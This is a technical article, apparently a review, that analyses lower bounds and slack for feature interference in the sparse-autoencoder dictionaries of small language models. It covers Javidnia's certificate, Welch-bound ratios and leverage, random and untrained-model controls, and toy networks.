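| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the full dictionary to give the same bound as the 60 atoms, its smallest weight would have to be about 0.002. Raising the threshold too far leaves too few atoms to force much overlap, so the best subset is usually of intermediate size. The bound is also sensitive to *r*. For the 60 atoms, it rises to 15 if *r* is 10, and falls to 1.5 if *r* is 40 and to zero if *r* is 60.

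Large weights are less rare than one might expect because a low effective rank produces them. If *G* has equal diagonal entries and an effective rank of 20, the root mean square weight among 256 atoms is about 0.22.

One can find the subset by building a graph that connects two atoms whenever their weight is at least τ, then looking for a group in which every atom connects to every other. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard in general, but a quick search that misses it still gives a valid, though weaker, bound. The inequality holds for every subset and threshold at once, so one can also try many thresholds and keep the best result without any statistical correction.

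Javidnia's paper does not give the thresholds, the values of *r*, the subset sizes or the search method, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical certificate covers 30 atoms or 200.

The matrix *G* is easy to handle at width 256, but like the Gram matrix it grows with the square of the width. Javidnia suggests diagonal, block or low-rank approximations for large dictionaries. A diagonal approximation would be useless here because it sets all the weights between different atoms to zero.

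### Coverage, slack and the absence of violations

Javidnia repeated the Llama analysis with five random seeds. In each run, 34 or 35 of the 40 clusters got a positive bound (85 to 87.5 percent coverage). The median slack ranged from 7.2 to 8.2, and the smallest slack in any run was 1.18. The seeds affected gradient sampling and the later computations, but all five runs used the same activations and clusters, so they provide little evidence of how much the results would change with new text.

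No cluster violated its bound, as the theorem guarantees when its conditions hold, which they do here by construction. A violation would have meant a rounding problem or a programming error, such as not rescaling the atoms to length one. The check can't catch every bug. If the gradients had come from the wrong layer, the weights would have been wrong on both sides of the inequality, and it would still have held. Random atoms with random weights would also pass, so the empirical findings are the coverage and the slack.

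Coverage and slack have to be read together, because it is easy to improve coverage by making slack worse. Estimated weights are almost never exactly zero, so whenever *r* is below 256, one can take the whole dictionary as the subset, use its smallest weight as the threshold and get a positive bound, however tiny. Coverage below 100 percent presumably reflects a minimum threshold or some other rule in the search, and without knowing that rule, 87.5 percent is hard to interpret. The median slack leaves out the clusters with a bound of zero, where the ratio is undefined.

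Changing the dictionary made little difference. Javidnia tried widths of 128, 256 and 512, each with two settings for how strongly the sparse coding favours few active atoms. Coverage stayed between 85 and 90 percent and median slack between 6.7 and 8.6. Wider dictionaries offer more atoms to choose from, but they may not have helped because *G* grows with the dictionary, and its effective rank may grow too.

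The number of clusters mattered slightly more. Using 64 clusters instead of 128 gave a positive bound for 36 of the 40 analysed and a median slack of 5.8. Using 256 clusters gave a positive bound for 38 and a median slack of 6.5.

Javidnia also applied the procedure to layer 16 of two other small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 2B IT, with dictionaries of 256 atoms. The last row of the table concerns a load index, explained below.

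| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with a positive bound, of 40 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| Coverage | 87.5% | 95% | 100% |
| Smallest slack | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Median slack | 7.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Largest slack | 47.9 | 57.0 | 19.4 |
| Correlation of load index with interference | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.08 |

Gemma has the highest coverage and the lowest median slack, so its higher coverage did not come from accepting looser bounds. The cause could be its weights, projected atoms or effective ranks, but these summary figures are not enough to tell which.

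### Does a crowded cluster have more interference?

The certificate counts atoms in a dictionary, whether or not they are active together. To measure how crowded a cluster is in use, Javidnia defines a jamming index, called the load index here, which compares the typical number of active atoms with the effective rank:

$$J = \frac{\text{mean of } (|z_1| + |z_2| + \cdots)^2 / (z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \cdots)}{R_{\text{eff}}(G)}$$

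The numerator is a soft count of active atoms. Two atoms of equal strength count as 2, while two atoms with strengths of 1 and 0.4 count as 1.96/1.16, or about 1.7. A high index means that many atoms are active relative to the number of effective dimensions.

If this index predicted interference, it would be a warning sign that takes little compute to calculate. It seemed to do so in Llama, where its correlation with the measured interference among all the projected atoms was 0.63 across the 40 clusters. The correlation was 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma. With 40 clusters, a correlation near zero is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so there could still be a weak relationship in those two models, but one as strong as Llama's seems unlikely.

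Part of the Llama correlation may come from the way Javidnia constructed the two quantities. The effective rank is in the denominator of the index, and it also sets the number of dimensions into which the procedure compresses the atoms. A low effective rank therefore raises the index and forces more overlap, regardless of how many atoms are active. This makes the lack of a correlation in Qwen and Gemma more surprising.

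The result also varies within Llama, as Javidnia found by repeating the analysis at six depths.

| Layer of Llama | Clusters with a positive bound, of 40 | Median slack | Correlation of load index with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 39 | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 36 | 8.3 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 35 | 7.2 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 36 | 7.1 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 36 | 6.0 | 0.07 |

Coverage and slack change little with depth, but the correlation ranges from 0.07 to 0.81. It also falls to 0.38 at layer 16 when Javidnia divides the activations into 256 clusters. Since Javidnia tested only one layer of Qwen and one of Gemma, the difference between the models could be partly due to depth. Either way, the load index is not a reliable substitute for measuring the interference.

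### The missing random control

As a control, Javidnia replaces each cluster's principal directions with random perpendicular ones in an appendix and reruns two other measurements from the paper. Shearing, which compares two ways of matching up the directions of neighbouring clusters, rose from a median of 0.21 to 0.64. Holonomy, which measures how far a direction ends up from where it began after passing through a loop of clusters, rose from a mean of 0.55 to 1.00. Javidnia reports no coverage or slack for this control, so it does not test the certificate. The dictionaries and gradients behind the certificate do not depend on the replaced directions.

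A relevant control would replace the 256 learned atoms of each cluster with random ones, keep the activations and gradients, and repeat every later step. Borobia and colleagues use matched random dictionaries this way for their own measure of interference. Random atoms might well give many positive bounds too. A positive bound needs only large weights and a low effective rank, and both will occur if a few directions dominate the gradients, because the slopes along almost any two atoms will then be related. Until someone runs that comparison, the coverage of 87.5 percent could reflect either what the dictionaries learned or how concentrated the gradients are.

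## Finding out why a valid bound is loose

A slack of 7 may arise because the proof threw information away or because the atoms overlap more than they have to, so six sevenths of the interference is not necessarily avoidable. For Javidnia's certificate, one can separate these two causes exactly.

### Splitting the slack into two factors

The certificate covers *s* atoms in *r* dimensions whose pairwise weights $W_{ij}$ are all at least τ. Its proof loses something at two points. It replaces every weight with τ, and it replaces the sum of squared overlaps with the least value possible for *s* directions in *r* dimensions. Multiplying and dividing by the actual sum of squared overlaps gives one factor for each loss:

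$$\text{slack} = \frac{\sum_{i\ne j} W_{ij}K_{ij}^2}{\tau \sum_{i\ne j} K_{ij}^2} \times \frac{\sum_{i\ne j} K_{ij}^2}{s^2/r - s}$$

The first factor, the weight factor, is the mean weight divided by the threshold τ. The mean counts each pair in proportion to its squared overlap. The factor is at least 1 because no weight in the subset is below τ, and at most 1/τ because no weight exceeds 1.

The second, the overlap factor, depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ of the projected atoms' Gram matrix, whose mean is *s*/*r*. Written with these eigenvalues, and with the diagonal entries of *K* set to 1, the identity for the exact gap above the Welch minimum is

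$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{r}\lambda_m^2 = \frac{s^2}{r} + \sum_{m=1}^{r}\Big(\lambda_m - \frac{s}{r}\Big)^2$$

Subtracting the *s* diagonal entries and dividing by the minimum gives

$$\text{overlap factor} = 1 + \frac{\sum_m (\lambda_m - s/r)^2}{s^2/r - s}$$

*Auto-tuning unit norm frames* (2010) defines a set's distance from tightness as the square root of that numerator. This distance is zero when the atoms cover the *r* dimensions evenly.

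The table works through two invented clusters with the same slack.

| | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms *s*, dimensions *r* | 60, 20 | 30, 20 |
| Threshold τ | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Least sum of squared overlaps | 120 | 15 |
| Certified bound | 6 | 3 |
| Eigenvalues | four of 7, sixteen of 2 | two of 6, eighteen of 1 |
| Squared deviations from *s*/*r* | 80 | 45 |
| Actual sum of squared overlaps | 200 | 60 |
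| Overlap-weighted mean weight | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Measured weighted interference | 42 | 21 |
| Weight factor | 4.2 | 1.75 |
| Overlap factor | 1.67 | 4 |
| Slack | 7 | 7 |

The weights account for 74 percent of the slack in the first cluster and 29 percent in the second, measured on a logarithmic scale, where the factors' contributions add up.

A large weight factor is a weakness of the proof, and one can reduce it without changing the atoms. Suppose 30 of the 60 atoms in the first cluster have pairwise weights of at least 0.2. The original bound uses only 0.05 of each weight, so those 30 atoms contribute a further (0.2 − 0.05) × 15, or 2.25. This raises the bound from 6 to 8.25 and reduces the slack to 5.1.

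A large overlap factor has two possible sources, and one is uneven eigenvalues. The second cluster's atoms overlap as much as 30 directions spread evenly over 10 dimensions would, although 20 dimensions are available. Real dictionaries can be uneven too. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a dictionary learned from the image model DINO that has higher coherence and lower effective rank than an optimally spread arrangement.

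The other source is a subset with barely more than *r* atoms, which makes the denominator small. Even random directions have an overlap factor of about (*s* − 1)/(*s* − *r*). In 20 dimensions, that is 1.08 for 256 atoms, 1.5 for 60 atoms, 2.9 for 30 atoms and 20 for 21 atoms. Raising τ leaves fewer atoms in the subset, so it tends to reduce the weight factor and increase the overlap factor.

Javidnia's paper gives only the product of the two factors, but a little can still be inferred from it. In the Llama cluster with a slack of 1.18, neither factor was above 1.18, so the atoms were spread almost evenly and the weights that mattered were close to the threshold. In the cluster with a slack of 47.9, a threshold of 0.05 would limit the weight factor to 20, so the overlap factor would be at least about 2.4. At the median slack of about 7, either factor could be the larger one.

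### How the bound depends on dictionary width

Since *s* cannot exceed the number of atoms *N*, the certificate is at most $\tau(N^2/r - N)$ for any network. Javidnia's main runs gave every cluster 256 atoms, so a cluster in which the model uses 50 features would get as many atoms as one in which it uses 500. Differences between the clusters' bounds therefore reflect their weights and effective ranks, not the number of features the model uses in each.

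Above *r* atoms, the bound grows roughly with the square of *s*. Listing every atom in a dictionary twice doesn't change the network. It doesn't change the effective rank either, because the squared trace of *G* and the trace of $G^2$ both quadruple. The 60 atoms of the first cluster become 120, and every pair still meets the threshold, since two copies of one atom have a weight of 1. The certified bound rises from 6 to 30 and the measured interference from 42 to 288, although the dictionary contains nothing new. The slack rises only from 7 to 9.6.

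Something similar happens with real dictionaries. Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries of three widths for the same layer of Pythia-160m. For each, they divided the interference under the best linear readout by the Welch minimum. The ratio was 1.067 at 4,096 atoms, 1.075 at 32,768 and 1.073 at 65,536. Over that range, the smallest possible total of squared overlaps rises from about 17,700 to 5.5 million, so you can't tell from a flat ratio whether the certified amount stayed the same.

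Javidnia takes the stability of coverage and slack at widths of 128, 256 and 512 as a sign that the interference is a structural property of the cluster rather than a modelling artefact. The doubled dictionary would also pass this stability test. A better test would compare the bound per ordered pair, which doubling raises only from 0.0017 to 0.0021 for the first cluster.

### Overlap that appears only after projection

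The 256 atoms in each Llama cluster need not overlap in the original 3,072 dimensions, so any overlap the certificate guarantees comes from projecting them onto *r* dimensions and rescaling them to length one.

Perpendicular atoms show how much overlap that step can create. Their overlap in the retained dimensions exactly cancels their overlap in the discarded ones, so removing the discarded dimensions can leave the projections overlapping. If *r* is 20, the projections of 256 perpendicular atoms keep on average at most 8 percent of their squared length, and the squared overlaps between them add up to less than 20. Stretching the projections back to length one raises that sum to at least 3,020.8, so most of the certified overlap in this case would come from the stretching.

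Learned atoms are probably not perpendicular. They should also keep more of their length after projection, since Javidnia fits both the atoms and the principal directions to the same cluster's activations. One can check both by reporting the average squared length that remains after projection and the overlaps in the full space.

Javidnia calls the interference forced, which is accurate for the projected atoms because any 60 unit directions in 20 dimensions have interference that sums to at least 120. The network is under this constraint only if its later layers respond only to those 20 dimensions. A rough test is to compute what share of the gradients' squared length lies in them. A share of 95 percent would make "forced" a fair description of the model, at least for small changes in the activation, while a share of 30 percent would suggest that the constraint comes mostly from the analysis's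 projection onto 20 dimensions.

*r* is an estimate. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio, the formula behind the effective rank, is highly biased when samples are few, and offers a corrected version. With 512 samples and roughly normal gradients, a true effective rank of 100 would be estimated at about 84, and a true rank of 20 at about 19. Real gradients may have heavier tails, which would make the bias worse. The certificate stays valid because it uses whatever *r* the procedure produces, but a lower *r* gives a higher bound.

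### Measuring interference instead of bounding it

Someone who has the dictionary can compute its overlaps directly. Javidnia had to calculate the actual interference to report the certificate's slack. Since the measured interference is 42, the certificate's lower bound of 6 adds nothing to what we know about how much these atoms interfere.

The bound can also help estimate how much of the interference follows merely from putting so many atoms into so few dimensions. The weighted certificate estimates this poorly when the weight factor is large. In the first cluster, it accounts for 6 of the 42 units, or 14 percent. The unweighted minimum accounts for 120 of the 200 units of squared overlap, or 60 percent.

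An upper limit on the least possible interference helps narrow this down. Suppose the 1,770 pair weights stay fixed, with a plain mean of 0.15, and the 60 atoms are moved to the positions of an evenly spread arrangement, whose squared overlaps add up to 120. The weighted interference, averaged over every way of assigning atoms to positions, is 0.15 × 120, or 18, so at least one assignment gives 18 or less. The true minimum for these weights is therefore between 6 and 18, so 24 to 36 of the 42 units are avoidable. This is an idealization, because moving an atom would also change its weights.

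An experiment can show that some overlap is avoidable. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) started from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 atoms for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on squared overlaps. They then fixed its decoder, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 and fine-tuned the model around it. To limit computation, they measured overlap on 100 random sets of 1,024 active atoms. The Welch bound is zero for each set because the layer has more dimensions (2,304) than the set has atoms, but the measured overlap still varied with the penalty. It was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as the penalty grew, while accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly.

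The width was the same throughout, so the numbers of atoms and dimensions cannot explain the overlap that the penalty removed. But Miller and colleagues changed the model as well as the dictionary, so their result shows only that an adapted model can work with less overlap, not that the original model's features overlapped unnecessarily.

### When the directions are unknown

A lower bound is more useful when the feature directions are unknown, because the interference can't then be measured directly. The plain Welch bound suits this case because it depends only on the dimension and the number of features.

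Javidnia's certificate cannot serve this purpose because it needs a dictionary. Its weights are slopes along known atoms, and its subset is a list of those atoms. The defence therefore applies only to the simpler bound, where the difficulty is the number of features instead.

The width of a dictionary can't supply that number, and neither can a theorem about storage. Garg and colleagues prove how many features a layer could hold, which may be far more than training put there. Shi and colleagues add that a collection of neuron labels doesn't establish the number of features or their geometry. They propose counting the features that a single decoder can read to a stated accuracy and dividing by the dimension. For the Llama layer, a ratio above 1 would require more than 3,072 such features.

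Even that count could be misleading. Linear probes for "the text is in French", "the text is in Spanish" and "the text is in French or Spanish" could find three directions, but the third property is the sum of the first two, so its direction may lie in the plane they span. Its overlap with them would then be unavoidable and of little interest. Good evidence would have to show that the properties vary separately.

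A reliable count would still guarantee little about any particular feature. Garg and colleagues point out that if the readouts may differ from the feature directions, applying the rank argument once to the whole set guarantees only one interfering pair. They use Turán's theorem to show that many pairs must interfere. The theorem limits how many connections a graph can have if it contains no large fully connected group, and they apply it to the graph that connects features that do not interfere.

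### A second loose bound, on mismatch between clusters

Javidnia's paper contains another lower bound that is valid but sometimes extremely loose. It concerns neighbouring clusters, each with its own 32 coordinates for describing activations. Javidnia translates one cluster's coordinates into the other's in two ways. One is a rotation fitted to activations near the boundary between the clusters, and the other comes from comparing the clusters' principal directions. The mismatch is the mean squared distance between the two translations over the boundary activations.

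Let $v_1, \dots, v_{32}$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of average coordinate products for those activations, which measure how strongly the activations extend in each of 32 perpendicular directions. Let $\delta_m^2$ be the squared difference between the two translations for a unit step in direction *m*. Then

$$\text{mismatch} = \sum_m v_m\,\delta_m^2 \;\ge\; v_{\min}\sum_m \delta_m^2$$

The slack is the $\delta_m^2$-weighted mean of the eigenvalues divided by the smallest eigenvalue. Like the weight factor, it is an average divided by a minimum, but here no threshold keeps the minimum away from zero.

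| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbouring clusters | 173 | 170 | 191 |
| Median slack | 7.8 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Mean slack | 14.6 | 39,653 | 28.5 |
| Largest slack | 400 | 5,368,921 | 2,074 |

In the worst Qwen pair, the smallest eigenvalue was about one five-millionth of the weighted mean, so the activations near that boundary hardly extend in one of the 32 directions. This pair accounts for about 80 percent of Qwen's mean slack, so Javidnia recommends the median.

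Leaving out the weakest directions tightens the bound, much as choosing a subset of atoms tightens the interference certificate. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 4 and 0.001 and a squared difference of 0.5 in each. The mismatch is 2.0005. The bound from both directions is 0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.001, which is about 2,000 times smaller than the mismatch. The bound from the first direction alone is 4 × 0.5, or 2. This mismatch, too, can be computed exactly, so the improved bound is mainly useful for showing which directions the mismatch comes from.

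Slack can fall even when the geometry gets worse. In Javidnia's control with random principal directions, the median slack of this bound fell from 8.1 to 3.9 and the largest from 400 to 42, although the two translations disagreed about three times as much. Javidnia attributes the fall to the larger mismatch, but that cannot be the cause by itself, since doubling every $\delta_m$ multiplies both the mismatch and its bound by four, so it leaves the slack unchanged. The slack probably fell because the activations extend more evenly along random directions than along principal ones, which brings the smallest eigenvalue closer to the average.

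### What to report with a certificate

The following procedure shows what a bound depends on. It uses only quantities already computed for the certificate, except in step 5, which requires repeated runs.

1. Give the coverage, with the rule that decides when the search stops and returns zero. Give the median slack over the clusters with a positive bound, and the largest slack beside it.
2. For each cluster, list the subset size *s*, the dimension *r*, the threshold τ and the bound itself. Dividing the bound by *s*(*s* − 1) makes subsets of different sizes comparable.
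3. Compute the weight factor and the overlap factor, and check that their product equals the slack. Compare the overlap factor with (*s* − 1)/(*s* − *r*) to see whether the subset is simply too close to *r* in size.
4. Compare the overlaps before and after projection, and give the share of the atoms' squared length and of the gradients' squared length that the *r* dimensions retain.
5. Repeat the analysis at several dictionary widths on the same activations, for example 128, 256 and 512 atoms. Report how *s*, *r* and the bound per pair change, as well as the slack.
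6. Name the dominant factor. If it is the weight factor, try nested subsets before drawing conclusions about the model. If it is the overlap factor and *s* is well above *r*, look at the eigenvalues to find the directions in which the atoms crowd together.

The entry for the first invented cluster would list 60 atoms in 20 dimensions, a threshold of 0.05, a bound of 6 and a slack of 7. It would split the slack into a factor of 4.2 from the weights and a factor of 1.67 from the overlaps, compared with 1.5 for random directions.

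## Comparing a dictionary with random directions

Interference within a few percent of the Welch minimum is evidence of learning only if untrained directions do worse. There is some support for the idea that training produces such low interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a toy model of superposition in which capacity is highest for tight frames, the arrangements whose mean interference is exactly the minimum. Borobia and colleagues could not find a comparison with untrained directions in the work they built on, so they made one using a statistic called leverage.

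### Leverage and the best linear readout

As before, the matrix $A$ has the $N$ atoms as its columns. Let $S = AA^\top$, and assume that the atoms span all $d$ dimensions, so that $S$ has an inverse. The leverage of atom $i$ is

$$h_i = a_i^\top S^{-1} a_i$$

It is a number between 0 and 1, and the $N$ leverages add up to $d$, so their mean is $d/N$.

Leverage determines how little interference a linear readout of the atom can have. Take any readout vector $r$ with a gain of one, meaning $\langle r, a_i\rangle = 1$. Its squared inner products with all the atoms add up to $r^\top S r$. By a version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

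$$1 = \langle r, a_i\rangle^2 \;\le\; (r^\top S r)(a_i^\top S^{-1} a_i) = (r^\top S r)\,h_i$$

so $r^\top S r$ is at least $1/h_i$. Atom $i$ itself contributes 1 to that sum, which leaves at least $1/h_i - 1$ for the interference from the others. The readout $S^{-1}a_i/h_i$ achieves exactly this. Borobia and colleagues note that the solution is an old one, the Capon beamformer of 1969, which picks up a signal from one direction while suppressing the rest.

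An atom with leverage 1 has a component outside the span of the other atoms, so a readout can isolate it completely. If its leverage $h_i$ is below 1, the atom is exactly a weighted sum of the others, and the smallest possible sum of squared weights is $h_i/(1-h_i)$. When leverage is low, many small contributions from other atoms can therefore add up to the atom.

Consider three atoms in a plane, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2, a_3 = (\tfrac14, \pm\tfrac{\sqrt{15}}{4})$.

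| Atom | Leverage | Squared interference, read with the atom itself | Squared interference, best readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 8/9 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| $a_2$ | 5/9 | 0.828 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 5/9 | 0.828 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1.781 | 1.725 |

The best readout for $a_2$ is about (0.4, 0.93). Compared with $a_2$ itself, it picks up more of $a_1$ (0.4 instead of 0.25) but less of $a_3$ (−0.8 instead of −0.875).

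### When the ratio to the Welch bound equals 1

The Welch bound puts the total squared interference at no less than $N(N-d)/d$. Dividing the dictionary's own minimum by this gives the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{d}{N(N-d)} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{h_i} - 1\right)$$

The leverages add up to $d$, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives $\sum 1/h_i \ge N^2/d$. The ratio is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when every atom has leverage $d/N$. For the three atoms above, the ratio is 1.725/1.5, or 1.15.

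Reading those atoms with their own directions would give a ratio of 1.19, which is the product of 1.15 for the dictionary and 1.03 for the readout. The readout factor is always 1 when the ratio is computed with the best readouts, so that ratio doesn't measure the decoder a network uses.

With $c = d/N$ for the mean leverage, the excess over 1 is

$$\rho - 1 = \frac{d}{N(N-d)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(h_i - c)^2}{c^2\, h_i}$$

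Each squared deviation is divided by the atom's leverage, so a deviation of a given size counts more for a low-leverage atom. For example, an atom at half the mean leverage adds three times as much as an atom at 1.5 times the mean.

The calculation assumes unit-length atoms and can give a very different answer if their lengths vary. The three directions at 120 degrees each have a leverage of 2/3, and the ratio is 1. Shortening the first to a tenth of its length lowers its leverage to 0.02 and raises the ratio to 33, although no direction has changed.

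### Several copies of one basis

A useless dictionary can have a ratio of exactly 1. For example, if a dictionary consists of *k* copies of the same *d* perpendicular unit directions, then *N* = *kd* and $AA^\top$ is *k* times the identity matrix. Every leverage is then 1/*k*, which equals *d*/*N*, so the ratio is 1.

With four copies in 768 dimensions, there are 3,072 atoms, and the smallest possible squared interference is 3 for each. All of it comes from the atom's three duplicates, each with an overlap of 1. As with the doubled axes of the plane, no decoder can tell the four features apart.

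A random dictionary of the same size has almost the same total, about 3 per atom, but the total is spread over 3,071 other atoms, each typically with an interference of about 0.03. A single active feature would therefore be easy to read out. The ratio is the same in both cases because it depends only on each atom's total, not on how many other atoms contribute to it.

### Why random directions come so close

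The matrix $AA^\top$ is the sum of the *N* matrices $a_i a_i^\top$. For random directions, with *N* much larger than *d*, this sum is nearly *N*/*d* times the identity. Every leverage is therefore close to *d*/*N*, and the ratio is close to 1 without any learning.

Borobia and colleagues drew one random dictionary for each of seven shapes, with between 4.5 and 85.3 atoms per dimension. The ratios ranged from 1.0000 to 1.0005. One draw per shape is a small sample, but more draws would hardly change the result because the leverages vary so little at these sizes (their standard deviation is 0.5 to 2 percent of the mean).

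The comparison must use the same kind of readout for the dictionary and the random directions. If each random direction is its own readout, the mean squared interference is about 1/*d*, and the ratio is about *N*/(*N* − *d*). In 128 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues measured ratios of 1.999 with twice as many atoms as dimensions and 1.066 with 16 times as many. Using the best readouts for a trained dictionary but plain inner products for the random directions could therefore make the dictionary look better solely because of the readouts.

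### Measurements on 40 released matrices

Borobia and colleagues applied the calculation to 40 published matrices. They sometimes describe all 40 as sparse autoencoders, but their list of measurements has 24 autoencoder decoders and 16 matrices of a different kind. The table covers only the 24 autoencoder decoders.

| Model | Decoders | Dimension | Atoms | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Random control |
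|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.0055 | 1.1849 | 1.0001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.0178 | 1.2018 | 1.0000 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.0306 | 1.1704 | 1.0001 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 768 | about 4,000 to 65,536 | 1.0674 | 1.0749 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 576 | 36,864 | 1.0105 | 1.1351 | 1.0001 |

The other 16 come from LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. Each is the down-projection of one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the matrix that converts the outputs of 4,608 neurons into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its columns are the directions the neurons add to the activation. These directions are part of the model rather than estimates of its features, but a neuron need not correspond to a single feature. The lowest ratio among the 16 matrices is 1.0083.

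All 40 matrices have a higher ratio than the random control of the same shape, but the gap is not large. The ratios range from 1.0055 to 1.2018. At the top of that range, the best readouts have 20 percent more squared interference than the Welch minimum, so a typical interference is about 10 percent larger.

So the trained directions are slightly harder to read linearly than random ones would be. But they are better for reconstructing activations, which is what autoencoders are trained to do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed an autoencoder's decoder at random directions and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 160 active atoms per token, this autoencoder explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained one of the same type.

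The ratio varies far more with layer than with dictionary width. In each of the three Qwen models, it is highest at an intermediate layer and lowest at the deepest layer measured. SmolLM2 and LFM2.5 do not follow this pattern. For example, SmolLM2's ratio is lowest at layer 3.

Width does affect the spread of the leverages, but the ratio mostly doesn't reflect this. Across the three Pythia dictionaries the ratio stays near 1.07, while the coefficient of variation of the leverages (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rises from 0.276 to 0.469. If the leverages were spread evenly around their mean, a coefficient of 0.469 would imply a ratio of about 1.2. The actual ratio is 1.073 because most of the spread is above the mean, where it has little effect on the ratio. At layer 9 of Qwen3-1.7B, a coefficient of 0.331 would suggest a ratio of about 1.12, but the actual ratio is 1.185, so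 some atoms there must have unusually low leverage. Those atoms are the ones to examine, and low leverage also limits how many features can be active before linear readout must fail.

### Autoencoders trained on an untrained model

Autoencoder training might produce uneven leverage on any data. Comparing a dictionary with random directions can't rule this out, because random directions aren't fitted to anything, but comparing two released sets of autoencoders can. EleutherAI's *sae-SmolLM2-135M-64x* contains autoencoders for the MLPs of ten layers of a small language model, with 64 atoms per dimension. EleutherAI also released a matching set for a randomly initialized copy of the model. According to Borobia and colleagues, the two sets have the same training recipe, data, layers and width.

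| Layer | Trained model | Randomly initialized model | Random model's excess as a share of the trained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0512 | 1.0038 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.0105 | 1.0045 | 43% |
| 6 | 1.0216 | 1.0057 | 26% |
| 9 | 1.0207 | 1.0061 | 29% |
| 12 | 1.0302 | 1.0063 | 21% |
| 15 | 1.1160 | 1.0063 | 5% |
| 18 | 1.1351 | 1.0064 | 5% |
| 21 | 1.0253 | 1.0063 | 25% |
| 24 | 1.0355 | 1.0065 | 18% |
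| 27 | 1.0319 | 1.0065 | 20% |

The ratio is lower for the random model in all ten layers. Borobia and colleagues say it returns to the minimum, which is nearly right. Random directions of this shape have a ratio of 1.0001, which is lower than the random model's, so fitting an autoencoder creates some unevenness. This unevenness is a small part of the excess in layers 15 and 18, but could account for almost half of it in layer 3.

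Most of the excess therefore depends on the model having been trained. It is less clear whether the excess comes from the model's features, because training also changes the overall distribution of activations. Activations in trained models often vary much more in some directions than in others, and this alone can make leverage uneven.

Korznikov and colleagues describe a different random control that would test for that. They draw directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations and rescale them to length one. If the covariance has an effective rank *q* much smaller than *d*, the ratio for such directions should be roughly 1 + 2/*q*. An effective rank of 20 would give about 1.1, with no features involved. Borobia and colleagues compare only with uniformly random directions, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

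The choice of random model also matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested models at initialization and models whose weights were redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, autoencoders for the redrawn models were closer to those for the trained model than autoencoders for the models at initialization were. The SmolLM2 comparison uses only a model at initialization, so some of the difference may come from the scale of the weights rather than from what they encode. Still, the ratio distinguishes the two SmolLM2 models in every layer, whereas automated scores of how well atoms can be explained are often similar for trained and random models.

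### Small networks trained with two different losses

Borobia and colleagues also ran experiments with 400 small networks to see what determines the ratio during training. About 280 had some training, and the other 120 were untrained controls. In the basic task, a network receives a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and has to output the ReLU of each one. The network has only *d* neurons, usually for 2*d* inputs. Each input's weights into those neurons give its feature direction.

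Some networks were trained to minimize the squared error ($L^2$) and others the fourth power of the error ($L^4$). The table gives the ratios for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

| Neurons *d* | Trained with $L^4$ | Trained with $L^2$ | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0006 | 18.6 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 1.0003 | 25.0 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 1.0002 | 29.9 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 1.0001 | 32.3 | 1.0025 |

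The leverages depend strongly on the loss. In an earlier set of runs with 50 neurons, the leverages under $L^4$ all lay between 0.48 and 0.52. Under $L^2$ they ranged from 0.0092 to 0.9942, so some features were almost free of interference while others had a minimum interference of more than 100. A likely reason is that the fourth power heavily penalizes neglecting any one feature, whereas squared error penalizes a few large mistakes much less.

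Borobia and colleagues attribute the $L^2$ ratios to weight vectors of unequal length, the same effect as shortening one direction of the triangle. They remove this effect from the released decoders by rescaling the columns, so a ratio of 30 for these networks is not directly comparable to a ratio of 1.2 for a decoder. The length of an atom in a decoder is arbitrary, because a larger coefficient can make up for a shorter atom. But these networks receive inputs on a fixed scale, so a short weight vector makes a feature harder to read.

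The $L^4$ networks are closer to the minimum than random directions are, whereas the released dictionaries are farther from it. At 50 neurons, the ratio to the minimum is 1.0006 for the networks and 1.0187 for random directions, so the networks' excess is about a thirtieth as large. This comparison shows that training evened out the leverages; the 1.0006 alone would have been weak evidence. But the improvement over random directions is under 2 percent at 50 neurons and about 0.2 percent at 400.

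An even arrangement did not mean a lower error, either. In the earlier runs, the $L^2$ networks had a far worse ratio than the $L^4$ networks but a lower mean squared error on the task (0.00083 compared with 0.00119). This is unsurprising, since only the $L^2$ networks were trained to minimize that error.

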